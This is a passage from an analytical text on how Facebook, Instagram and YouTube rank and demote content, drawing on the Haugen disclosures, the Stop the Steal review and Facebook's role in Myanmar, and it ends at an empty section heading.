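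These are good reasons to keep single-case review, and Douek argues mainly against treating it as sufficient on its own. They are much weaker for ranking. Giving reasons, setting precedent and providing remedies all depend on a decision that somebody can contest, and a harmful sequence of permitted posts may contain no such decision. The cross-check opinion shows that the Board can examine a system well, but it did so only after a leak and a request from Meta.

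Chatham House's *Facebook's power under scrutiny as Trump ban upheld* (2021) argued that the Board should no longer be limited to content moderation, so that it could scrutinize amplification. Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the Board and a majority of the trustees who oversee the Board's funding. Meta also pays for the Board. It considered ending that support in 2026 before committing money through at least 2028, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. A wider remit would help only if it came with a right to the data that Facebook withheld in the Trump case. For a user like the fifteen-year-old, a panel would also need a record of everything her feed had shown her and some evidence of how she would have fared with a different feed.

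## Engagement data: borderline content and demotion

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, published a long note on how the company governs content. Much of it was about finding and removing posts that break the rules, but one part described a problem that removal could not solve. Facebook's research suggested that "no matter where we draw the lines for what is allowed", people on average engage more with a post as it gets close to the line, even when they later tell the company they dislike it. Zuckerberg proposed to demote such posts. (The Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) released a copy of the note along with an email from Facebook.)

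### The engagement curve

Zuckerberg graphed engagement against how close a post comes to being prohibited. Engagement rises steeply near the policy line, where the curve ends because Facebook removes prohibited posts. He wrote that the pattern appeared in almost every category of content. Suggestive photos that stopped short of nudity and offensive posts that fell outside Facebook's definition of hate speech both got more engagement. He thought the pattern might also hold for the groups people join and the pages they follow.

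Outsiders could make little use of this evidence because Zuckerberg gave no figures for the curve and did not say how Facebook measured closeness to the line. Tarleton Gillespie, a researcher at Microsoft Research and Cornell, writes in *Do Not Recommend?* (2022) that the graphs "look mathematical, but are not". Zuckerberg also did not say whether he meant engagement per view or total engagement. If he meant the total, ranking may have caused some of the rise, because it could already have been showing provocative posts to more people.

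The simplest explanation for the curve is that the more sensational a post is, the more people react to it. Removing prohibited posts then cuts off the top of a rising curve, so the highest point left is always just below the cut. Alternatively, the prohibition itself may attract people, so that a post becomes exciting because it is nearly forbidden. Zuckerberg compared the pattern to tabloids and cable news, which fits the simpler explanation better because they don't follow Facebook's rules. Gillespie doubts the whole idea, which he considers a very specific theory of culture and taste. He adds that treating the pattern as human nature lets Facebook act responsibly without admitting responsibility.

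### Moving the line and changing the score

Suppose a platform rates posts from 0 (bland) to 10 (extreme) and removes everything rated 9 or higher. Posts rated 2, 4, 6 and 8 get 22, 28, 38 and 52 reactions per thousand views, so an author who wants reactions does best at 8. If the platform starts removing everything rated 7 or higher, the author does best at 6, just under the new line, and still gets more reactions by being provocative than by posting at 2 or 4.

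The stricter rule has some benefit, since nobody sees the posts rated 8 and the peak drops from 52 to 38. If the prohibition itself attracts people, though, the peak may move without dropping. Zuckerberg accepted that moving the line is sometimes worth considering. He objected that it leaves the incentive in place, and it also removes posts that the platform had thought people should be free to publish.

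His fix was to train a classifier to detect borderline content and distribute posts less the closer they come to the line. He gave no formula. The simplest formula would multiply a post's ranking score by a number m, which is 1 for posts far from the line and shrinks as they approach it. In the table, the score before demotion is the reaction rate, and the multipliers are invented.

| Rating | Score before demotion | Multiplier m | Score after demotion |
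|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 1.00 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 28 | 0.70 | 19.6 |
| 6 | 38 | 0.45 | 17.1 |
| 8 | 52 | 0.25 | 13.0 |

The post rated 8 drops from first place to last, and authors no longer gain by getting closer to the line. This works only if the multiplier falls enough to outweigh the rise in engagement. Between ratings 6 and 8 engagement rises by 37%, so the multiplier has to drop by more than 27%. If it went only from 0.45 to 0.40, the post rated 8 would score 20.8 and still rank above the post rated 6.

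How much reach the post loses depends on its competition and on the user. Ranking last among four posts makes little difference if the user reads all four, but among a thousand candidates a low score usually means that she never scrolls that far. If a user's predicted reaction rate to the post rated 8 is 150 per thousand, the post scores 37.5 after demotion and stays at the top of her feed.

### Facebook's classifiers

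Facebook was already demoting posts when Zuckerberg wrote his note. Facebook's *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019) dates the company's "remove, reduce, and inform" strategy to 2016. In September 2021 the company published a list of what it demotes, which product director Anna Stepanov introduced in *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (2021). The list included clickbait and other low-quality material as well as borderline content.

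It also included posts that Facebook's systems predict are violations but that nobody has confirmed. Meta's *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards* lists hate speech, graphic violence, and suicide and eating disorders among the areas where it demotes such posts. If Meta later confirms the violation, it removes the post. How far a post is demoted can depend on the system's confidence and how often the author has broken the rules, according to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*. Gillespie thinks Facebook uses the same classifiers for removal and demotion, removing posts with high scores and demoting those that score a little lower.

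If so, one score is used both as the probability that a post breaks a rule and as a measure of how close the post comes to breaking it, which are different things. A post that quotes a racial slur to condemn it might score 60% because the software detects the slur, but a person who understood the post would not call it borderline.

Demoting uncertain posts can still be a reasonable compromise. Take 100 posts with a score of 60%, each of which would get a thousand views, and assume that 60 of them break a rule. Leaving them all up produces 60,000 views of violating posts. Removing them all takes 40,000 legitimate views from the other authors. Halving each post's views leaves 30,000 violating views and loses 20,000 legitimate ones. Sending all 100 to human reviewers would be better, but it takes time, and Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that reviewers were wrong in more than one in ten cases for some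 types of content.

Outsiders could not learn how often the classifiers were wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *Why Zuckerberg's "Independent Governance and Oversight" board is not gonna fly* complained that Facebook had defined "borderline" badly and that nobody knew how many of the posts its filters caught were false positives. It argued that people should not take the company's word without independent research.

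### YouTube's 2019 change

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of borderline videos and videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about the September 11 attacks. The change covered less than 1% of the content on YouTube and began in the United States. The videos stayed on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

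YouTube trained machine-learning models on human ratings of sampled videos. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, outside evaluators rated the videos using public guidelines, with up to nine opinions on each, and doctors advised on medical claims. The models then reviewed hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.

In June 2019, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported that views of this content from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the United States. In December, YouTube reported that, after more than 30 changes, Americans' watch time of such content from "non-subscribed recommendations" had fallen by 70% on average. It compared the 28 days to October 14 with the time in January when it first took action. Because the June figure measures views and the December figure measures watch time, they don't show a steady improvement from 50%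 to 70%.

YouTube chose the videos, made the changes and measured the result. Gillespie, following an earlier critic, writes that such claims are nearly impossible to confirm, especially when the category consists of whatever YouTube manages to identify. Suppose Americans spent 100 hours watching recommended borderline videos and the classifier recognized 60. Cutting those 60 hours by 70% would leave 18, plus the 40 the classifier missed, so the total would fall by 42%. YouTube did not explain in December how it had counted, so its figure may not have left out missed videos in this way.

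A before-and-after comparison also picks up changes in the news and in what people upload, which a randomized control group would have accounted for. Outsiders could record what YouTube recommended to test accounts, but they could not see how long real viewers watched. In December YouTube was still "exploring options" for letting external researchers study its systems. The changes probably caused most of the drop, because a company that controls recommendations can easily recommend something less, but YouTube is the only source for the drop's exact size.

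The figure also leaves out subscribers. Someone who subscribed to a conspiracy channel could keep getting its videos, and her viewing would not count in the 70%.

### A middle tier with little notice

Gillespie calls these practices "reduction" and argues that they are a form of content moderation, although companies often give the work to the teams that build recommendations. He relied on published policies, technical papers and background conversations with a dozen or more employees at five platforms. He describes three ways to reduce a post. A platform can leave it out of the pool of candidates, so that nobody gets it as a recommendation. It can keep the post in the pool but rank it lower, though a user whose history matches it closely may still see it near the top. Or it can do either only for some users, such as those under a certain age.

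He also asks why platforms demote posts they dislike instead of removing them. Demotion suits problems that change quickly or are hard to capture in a written rule. Employees also told him it is politically safer, because removing a post invites accusations of censorship. He suspects a financial motive too, since the platform keeps earning money from people who seek the material out.

Authors have much weaker protection against demotion than against removal. They can see that a post has been removed and can usually appeal, but a demoted post looks normal and gets fewer views, so its author may never learn there is anything to contest. When Gillespie wrote, platforms did not report how much content they demoted, and only Facebook spelled out its policies. In July 2021, Instagram users could infer that the app demoted posts when it let them choose how much sensitive content to see and "limit"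 was the default. European law has since required large platforms to explain many demotions to the people affected.

When platforms don't tell users that their posts have been demoted, users have to guess. Sex workers, YouTube creators and conservative commentators have all accused platforms of "shadowbanning", meaning secretly suppressing their posts, and some of them are probably right. Gillespie finds it disheartening that the best evidence comes from surveys of users who suspect it has happened to them. If a user's posts usually get a thousand views and now get four hundred, the user can't tell whether the cause is demotion, a dull post or a busy news day.

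Gillespie doubts that platforms could be fully transparent even if they wanted to, because a post has no "normal" reach to compare with. Although this is true of a single post, a platform could measure a demotion's average effect over many thousands of posts by exempting a random 1% of users from it. It could also tell authors that their posts were demoted without estimating the effect. One good reason to withhold these notices is that a spammer who received one for every demotion could keep adjusting his posts until the notices stopped.

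### After January 2025

Meta has since retreated from demotion, partly before 2025. In October 2023 it deleted its guideline on borderline content in favour of "a personalized ranking approach", according to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. Meta now makes such content less visible "for those who prefer not to see it".

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes. It also planned to end most demotions of posts that its systems predicted might break a rule, and to require greater confidence for the rest. Facebook had reduced the spread of material that fact-checkers rated false, but a Community Note does not affect a post's distribution. In July 2025 Meta deleted fourteen more guidelines, including those on sensationalist health content, suspicious virality and unsafe reporting about suicide. Meta gave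 a reason in its log for only one of the fourteen deletions, so it may still demote some of this material under another heading. The guideline on likely violations remains in place. In its report on the second half of 2025 under the EU's disinformation code, Meta said it was still evaluating which practices would apply after the January announcement.

Personalized demotion lets people who enjoy crude jokes keep seeing them, and Zuckerberg had promised users more control in 2018. But personalization weakens his argument about incentives. Suppose half the users in the earlier example prefer not to see borderline posts, the multipliers apply only to them, and both halves react at the same rates. Posts rated 2, 4, 6 and 8 then have average scores of 22.0, 23.8, 27.6 and 32.5, so an author again does best just below the line.

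Much also depends on how Meta learns who "prefers" not to see something. Zuckerberg originally observed that people engage with borderline posts they say they dislike. If Meta infers preferences from engagement, those people will keep getting the posts.

### Reach and repetition

When demotion works, it lets a platform limit the spread of a legal but nasty post without removing it. Applied to everyone, it can also take away an author's reward for being provocative. But the classifier still scores each post separately, by how close it comes to breaking a rule, and the demotion multiplier is the same whether the user is seeing her first such post of the day or her hundredth.

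Most of the dieting posts the fifteen-year-old sees might not be demoted at all, because a post about a woman skipping lunch before a wedding isn't close to promoting an eating disorder. But suppose the platform halves the score of every one. The girl lingers on these posts, so they score 60 in her feed, while everything else scores 20. After demotion they score 30 and still come first. For a classmate with only a mild interest, they drop from 25 to 12.5 and disappear below the rest. Total views fall, perhaps by a lot, but the girl sees as many of these posts as before, and users like her account for a larger share of the remaining views. A multiplier of 0.2 would push the posts down in her feed too, but it would also bury them for many people they don't hurt.

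A platform could instead base the multiplier on what she has already seen. If the multiplier were 1 / (1 + k/20), where k is the number of dieting posts she has seen that day, those posts would rank level with the rest of her feed once she had seen forty. The platform would have to recognize the topic, which is a different task from predicting a violation, and choose which topics to limit.

YouTube was already doing something similar in January 2019. In the post announcing its change to borderline videos, the company recalled complaints from viewers who got endless cookie videos after watching one snickerdoodle recipe. It had responded by drawing recommendations from a wider set of topics, and it listed this as a quality improvement, separate from its work on harmful content.

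## Internal experiments: the Facebook disclosures

Facebook had tested many ranking changes on its own users, but until 2021 outsiders mostly heard about those tests when the company chose to describe them. That year two former employees went public, and the documents one of them copied describe randomized tests on real feeds. Those tests could be used to answer questions that Zuckerberg's graph left open.

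### Zhang, Haugen and the documents

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook dismissed in 2020, had worked on fake engagement, meaning likes, comments and shares from fake accounts or from pages posing as people. In April 2021 she told the *Guardian* that Facebook had been slow to act against networks that helped governments, including those of Honduras and Azerbaijan. Fake likes can push a post up a ranked feed, but her evidence was mainly about the fake engagement itself.

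Frances Haugen's evidence was about the feed itself. A product manager on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, she copied more than 1,300 documents, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. Haugen's lawyers disclosed the documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and gave Congress redacted copies. Seventeen American news organizations, including CNN, read the redacted copies. They and a European group began publishing on October 25, a date they had agreed on to give Facebook time to answer questions, according to NBC San Diego.

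Gizmodo then worked with outside experts to release the documents themselves. By June 2023 it had published about 180 of them, roughly one in seven. It withheld others to protect junior employees and users, and to avoid revealing how Facebook fights sex trafficking and voter manipulation.

The published documents vary a lot as evidence. Some report experiments, such as one on how far a post can travel by resharing. Others are user surveys (including research on teenagers), interviews with political parties, or reviews of a crisis. Many are just employees arguing. Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users* quotes a note whose author reasoned that ranking by engagement risks favoring problematic content, insofar as that content is more engaging. This is a sensible argument rather than a finding, and colleagues disagreed in the comments. In Platformer's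 *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former integrity worker explains how the company's internal "posting culture" makes the leaks easy to misread.

### "Meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

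In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, one of the *Wall Street Journal* stories, Hagey and Horwitz report a second motive, which was employees' fear that users might eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. One data scientist later wrote that the teams studying the decline "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that professional video was part of the problem. The two motives are compatible, and an employee gave both in a training video, mentioning an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and adding that people will probably leave an app that is bad for them.

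Facebook then scored posts by how much "meaningful" interaction they produced. Each interaction earned points, and Facebook arranged the feed to maximize the total, which it called MSI. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5. An RSVP or a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. The table applies these points to two invented posts, each with a thousand viewers.

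| Interaction | Points each | Friend's puppy photo | Article about a local feud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 | 12 |
| Total points | | 170 | 490 |

The photo gets four times as many likes, but the article scores much higher because of its twelve comments. Facebook also multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers. If the article's multiplier were 1, the photo would need a multiplier of nearly 3 to match its score. Hagey and Horwitz do not give the multipliers, so readers cannot tell from the published points alone which of two posts would have ranked higher.

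The published point values are also the same for a friendly comment and an insult. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If half of the comments counted as significant, that half was worth as much as 240,000 likes before any multipliers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform.

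Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018. Traffic to Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, fell 46%, so the change does not seem to have rewarded every angry publisher. Despite Peretti's interest, Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously and wrote in a memo that their approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news".

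The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 indicated that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, while time spent declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Both results can be true, because people can comment more on a feed they like less.

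Facebook kept adjusting the metric. The documents Cameron and colleagues list include a plan to stop counting bullying and engagement bait toward MSI, and a test of giving "angry" reactions less influence on ranking.

### Reshares and political parties

Facebook's researchers traced much of the harmful content to reshares, writing that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares." This is a correlation, and people might share lurid stories under any ranking system. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach a viewer who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. He argued that harmful posts could go viral before Facebook caught them.

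That same month two researchers reported on interviews with political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some parties in Europe told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

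A party that runs a nasty campaign has a good reason to blame Facebook for it, and outsiders can't check an estimate from an unnamed party. Hagey and Horwitz add that insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics rose by 43% in the fifteen months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, but the clashes themselves could have caused the rise. Interviews may still be the best available way to study this effect. An A/B test would miss it because both groups of users would see the Polish party's extra attacks.

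### The downstream prediction

One part of the new formula, "downstream MSI", made a post more likely to appear in a user's feed if the system predicted that, once she reshared it, people further down the chain would comment on it or share it again.

Facebook has not published the formula, so this example uses a simple version with the MSI points. The system predicts a 2% chance that Ana will write a significant comment on an article and a 4% chance that she will reshare it without text. Her own interactions add 0.02 × 30 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.8 points to the article's score. If she reshares it, the system predicts three significant comments from her friends and their friends, worth 90 points, so the downstream part adds 0.04 × 90 = 3.6 points, for a total of 4.4. A friend's photo that scores 1.5 for Ana's own interactions and 0.1 downstream ranks below the article. Without the downstream part,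 the photo would rank higher, with 1.5 points to the article's 0.8.

More than 80% of the article's score comes from what other people would do with it. Ana gets the article because showing it to her is a good way to reach them, even though she would probably enjoy the photo more. In defense of this ranking, a post that starts a long conversation among her friends is sometimes valuable.

In early tests on health posts and civic posts (those about politics and social issues), reducing the downstream part of the formula helped curb the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two categories in the spring of 2020. The tests are the disclosures' most direct evidence that a ranking formula can increase the spread of harmful posts, because they altered the formula itself. Hagey and Horwitz do not say how large the reduction was, how long the tests ran or how Facebook identified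 false content.

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led the integrity team's work, briefed Zuckerberg on several proposals, including a wider version of this one. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing it but did not think Facebook could "go broad", and that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

The condition was hard to meet because Facebook had added the downstream prediction to the formula to increase interactions, and removing it would probably reduce them. The word "material" allowed a small loss, and Zuckerberg could have believed that MSI measured something people valued. But the team had questioned whether it did, at least for politics and news, and his condition made correcting the measure depend on the measure itself. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, later described a similar obstacle on Instagram, where safety staff needed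 the agreement of product teams with conflicting incentives.

Facebook sometimes put other goals ahead of engagement. Several days after the 2020 election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a secret score for the quality of news publishers, according to a *New York Times* article that skybrian quoted in the forum post *Roiled by election, Facebook struggles to balance civility and growth*. In August 2021, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said the downsides of relying on engagement for such sensitive subjects outweighed the benefits.

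### Turning ranking off

Haugen wanted Congress to go further and change Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, so that Facebook would be responsible for its ranking decisions. She thought the company would then give up engagement-based ranking, according to Social Media Today's *So what have we learned from the latest disclosure*.

In February 2018 a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users, roughly a million people. Kantrowitz's *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (2021) first reported the results, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes them at length. Engagement dropped significantly, and people hid 50% more posts. They saw more from Facebook Groups, and twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend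 had commented there. They also spent more time scrolling in search of something interesting, saw more advertisements as they scrolled, and earned Facebook more money.

Techdirt concludes that the test "pokes a pretty big hole" in the idea that removing recommendation algorithms would help. The test does count against simply switching ranking off, because hiding a post is a deliberate act and a 50% increase in hidden posts is hard to explain if people preferred the unranked feed. Facebook also made more money with ranking off during the test, which weakens the claim that it ranked posts purely to make money quickly. It kept ranking anyway, perhaps because it expected frustrated users to leave.

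The test is much weaker evidence about a platform that had never ranked its feed. In the May 2018 presentation "Is Ranking Good?", an employee argued that under ranking, adding friends had almost no downside, because the system would bury posts from people the user didn't care about. Friending had changed from "I care about you" to "I might conceivably care about something you share someday." When the researcher switched ranking off, users still had the long lists of friends and pages they had built under it. Given a year, they might have pruned those lists or stopped using Facebook.

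The published accounts of the test cover hides, engagement, the mix of posts and revenue, but they do not mention false or hateful content, so the unranked feed could have annoyed people more while misinforming them less. The test also did not include a feed ranked by something other than engagement, such as users' own ratings of whether a post was worth their time, which is closer to what Haugen's proposal would allow. Academic researchers have since run field trials on Facebook and other platforms and published their methods.

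The presentation and the test also seem to conflict on time spent. According to the presentation, usage falls immediately wherever ranking is off, but people in the February test spent more time scrolling. They may have opened the app less often and scrolled for longer, or the effect may have changed over the course of the test, but the published summaries do not resolve the discrepancy.

### The Stop the Steal review

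The disclosures also contain a review of a failure in which ranking may have played only a small part. In March 2021 a Facebook task force on harmful networks posted on the company's internal message board its analysis of Stop the Steal, the movement built on the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. BuzzFeed News published the text in April, after many employees lost access to it. Facebook said the authors had shared it widely by mistake and had restricted it themselves.

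The first Stop the Steal group appeared on election night. It gained more than 300,000 members within 24 hours, and Facebook removed it on November 5 because of hate and incitement in the comments. Replacement groups appeared immediately. Facebook's staff judged each group and page separately and could remove one only when its violations passed a threshold. They could do little about single posts and comments, which "individually tended not to violate", even when hate and misinformation surrounded them. Facebook staff wrote in an internal report that focusing on individual violations early on "made us miss the harm in the broader network". Different policies covered Stop the Steal and Storm the Capitol, a related slogan, so staff could not add up violations across the two.

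According to BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*, nearly 43% of Stop the Steal groups had at least five pieces of content that Facebook classed as violence or incitement, compared with 0.89% of all civic groups. But larger groups are more likely to reach a fixed count of five, even when their rate of incitement is no higher. If one comment in 10,000 were incitement in every group, a group with 1,000 comments would almost never reach five, while one with 100,000 would reach it about 97% of the time. Stop the Steal groups were among the fastest-growing on Facebook, so some of the gap may reflect their size.

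The authors learned more from how the groups grew. Invitations produced 67% of the joins, and 0.3% of the inviters sent 30% of the invitations. The largest group had 137 "super-inviters", who had each invited more than 500 people, and 88 of them were also administrators of other Stop the Steal groups. (BuzzFeed's news story attributes the 67% to these 137 people, but the full text attributes it to invitations in general.) Facebook had capped invitations at 100 per person per day, which still let someone invite 500 people in five days. Not all of the growth was organized, since a third of the members joined unprompted and 82% of the inviters invited fewer than ten people.

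This evidence points more to group invitations, a product feature, than to the ranking of posts. According to an NPR report carried by Red River Radio (2021), Facebook tried to stop recommending political groups to users before the election, but the movement grew anyway. Feeds may still have spread the groups' posts, but the review did not measure how much.

To find the movement's network, the authors started with the people who posted the most election-denying language. They added people who interacted with them and used similar language, or who a classifier predicted would do so. Of the 6,450 most active users, 4,025 had messaged one another or interacted with one another's posts. The authors took this as a sign of a cohesive movement, but they did not compare it with other communities, such as a large gardening community, whose most active members might be just as closely connected.

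The review stated that an individual's speech is protected but that the movement had normalized hate and election denial in a way that led to offline harm. This describes an aggregate harm, which appears only when many items or users are considered together. The review supports the idea that judging items or users separately missed a pattern, but it does not test how much the groups contributed to the attack on the Capitol.

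Facebook's rules on coordination mostly targeted fake accounts, the kind of abuse Zhang had worked on, but most Stop the Steal administrators were real people using their own accounts. The authors therefore proposed a policy on "coordinated authentic harm" that defined coordination more broadly and allowed more responses. Besides removing groups, Facebook could slow them down, for example by temporarily limiting features for super-inviters or for groups that people joined en masse after a removal. The authors also wanted standard tools for tracking how one movement turns into another, and planned to try their methods in Ethiopia and Myanmar.

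They had already tried some of this on the Patriot Party, a movement that grew out of Stop the Steal, and they credited those lessons with stopping it early. They had no comparison group, and they acknowledged that the Patriot Party's organizers had recruited poorly and that action against Stop the Steal may have helped their rival.

A democratic protest can also grow fast through a few energetic organizers, as the authors acknowledged. They also hesitated at the time because the people in the groups might have been "afraid and confused". Looking at the whole network would give a platform more information, but someone would still have to decide which movements are harmful, and an error would silence thousands of people at once.

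### Research on Reels

In 2026 the BBC reported on more internal research, in an article reprinted by MyJoyOnline. Much of it came from Motyl, who worked on ranking experiments at Meta. He said the company had launched Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, in 2020 without enough safeguards because it was racing to catch up with TikTok.

One paper compared comments on Reels with comments on Instagram's main feed. Comments that bullied or harassed someone were 75% more prevalent on Reels, compared with 19% for hate speech and 7% for comments that were violent or incited violence. These differences are relative, so if 4 in every 10,000 comment views on the main feed showed bullying, the figure on Reels would be 7. The figures cover comments, not videos. Reels may attract a different audience, or more comments from strangers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

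Other documents describe the mechanism more directly. According to one study, people engage disproportionately with posts that outrage them, so "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it". A former engineer, whom the BBC did not name, said that a senior vice-president had decided to stop limiting borderline content that users were engaging with, and that managers had attributed the decision to the falling share price. This is one person's account, and the BBC did not report how much more borderline content users saw as a result.

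Meta denied the claims, saying that "any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong," and pointed to its strict policies, its spending on safety and its new protections for teenagers. The denial is about intention, but a ranking system could amplify harmful posts without anyone at Meta wanting it to, which is roughly what the study described.

### Facebook's reply and the problem of selection

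Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone made a similar argument in 2021, saying, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," and noting that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the data scientists had claimed only that the 2018 change made things worse. Backstrom came closer to answering them when he said that any optimization gets exploited and that the integrity team existed to find and reduce the damage. Facebook said the Stop the Steal review was the product of one of many teams and "not a definitive report". It also denied withholding feed changes because of their effect on any one political party, though Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin argue in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that internal documents contradict this.

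The company complained more broadly that journalists had "cherry-picked" documents to cast it in a negative light, in ProMarket's (2021) paraphrase. The complaint has some merit. Kissane, a critic of the company, points out in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* that disclosures necessarily run counter to its public statements, since otherwise nobody would need to disclose them, and that excerpts probably leave out dissenting views.

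Selection matters most for claims about how often something happened. If Facebook ran a thousand ranking tests and Haugen copied the twenty most alarming, those twenty tell us little about the typical test. Selection casts less doubt on the reported result of any one test, although an alarming result picked from a thousand is more likely to be a fluke. Facebook acted on the downstream result, which suggests its staff believed it. The leak was not entirely one-sided, since the same documents included the no-ranking test, which counts against a remedy that many of Facebook's critics favored.

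A bigger obstacle is that readers outside Facebook mostly have only a summary of the methods, without the margin of error or the length of the test. A randomized test on a million people is strong evidence about whatever it measured, but readers need those details to interpret the result. Even Gizmodo's release omits two parts of a five-part series explaining MSI, because they contain sensitive information about Meta. Facebook could have answered the charge of cherry-picking by publishing its ranking tests in full, including those with favorable results.

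## Field investigations: Facebook in Myanmar

The violence in Myanmar is among the gravest harms blamed on a social media platform. Facebook's employees could test a ranking change on real feeds, but the people who investigated the company's role in the violence had to rely on interviews, collected posts and documents, and did most of their work after it had happened.

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of massacres, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. On November 19, 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide (Human Rights Watch, *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide*, 2026). The court estimated that about 10,000 Rohingya died (The Rio Times, *World Court Rules Myanmar Committed Genocide*,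 2026) and held that decades of discrimination and hate speech contributed to the genocide (LiveLaw, *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas*, 2026). Facebook was not a defendant because only states can be parties before the court.

Facebook arrived in Myanmar in 2011, and phones sold there soon came with the app installed. By 2018 an estimated 20 million of the country's 50 million people used it, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). For most of them, it was more or less the only part of the internet they used. Investigators agree that a great deal of anti-Rohingya hatred circulated on the platform but disagree about whether Facebook mainly failed to remove it or also spread it.

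### Posts that broke the rules and stayed up

Facebook's rules already prohibited dehumanizing attacks on ethnic groups, including comparisons with animals. Yet in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, Reuters journalist Stecklow (2018) documented more than 1,000 posts, comments and pornographic images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. The vast majority were still online in early August 2018, almost a year after the campaign began. A reviewer who understood these items could have removed many of them individually, without knowing anything about cumulative exposure.

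Reuters found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing problematic posts at Facebook spoke Burmese, and that before then most reviewers of Burmese content spoke English. Facebook's software also handled Burmese poorly, so the company relied heavily on users to report posts. Its translation tool turned a call to kill every Muslim in sight into an English sentence about a rainbow.

The company had warnings. In 2014 the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook during riots in Mandalay. A year later David Madden, the founder of a technology hub in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that people were using the platform to spread hatred much as broadcasters had used radio in Rwanda.

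Facebook's own figures also point to weak moderation. Of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, the company had found only 13% before a user reported it. In the third quarter of 2018 the share was 63%, and the company acted on about 64,000 items, according to Facebook (2018). It had hired more than 60 Myanmar-language reviewers by June 2018, as Global Voices reported. The rise suggests that Facebook could have found much more in 2017 if it had tried harder. The percentages cover only posts that Facebook caught, so they don't measure how much hate speech remained.

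A United Nations fact-finding mission investigated the atrocities, though Myanmar refused it entry. The mission wrote in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. The mission's detailed recommendations to platforms, which Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report* reprints, begin with moderation.

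Facebook then published BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which it had commissioned and paid for. BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, kept editorial control. Its summary, *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), stressed two points about users: most people in Myanmar were still learning to judge what they read online, and a minority of users wanted to incite violence. Newspapers treated the assessment as a confession by Facebook, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called it "anodyne".

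Facebook admitted failings in how it responded to other people's misuse of the platform. On the day the UN mission released its report, the company said it had been "too slow to act", according to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018). In November, Warofka's *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (2018) accepted BSR's conclusion that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using Facebook to incite violence. The company did not concede in either statement that its ranking had made the hatred more visible.

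### The case for amplification

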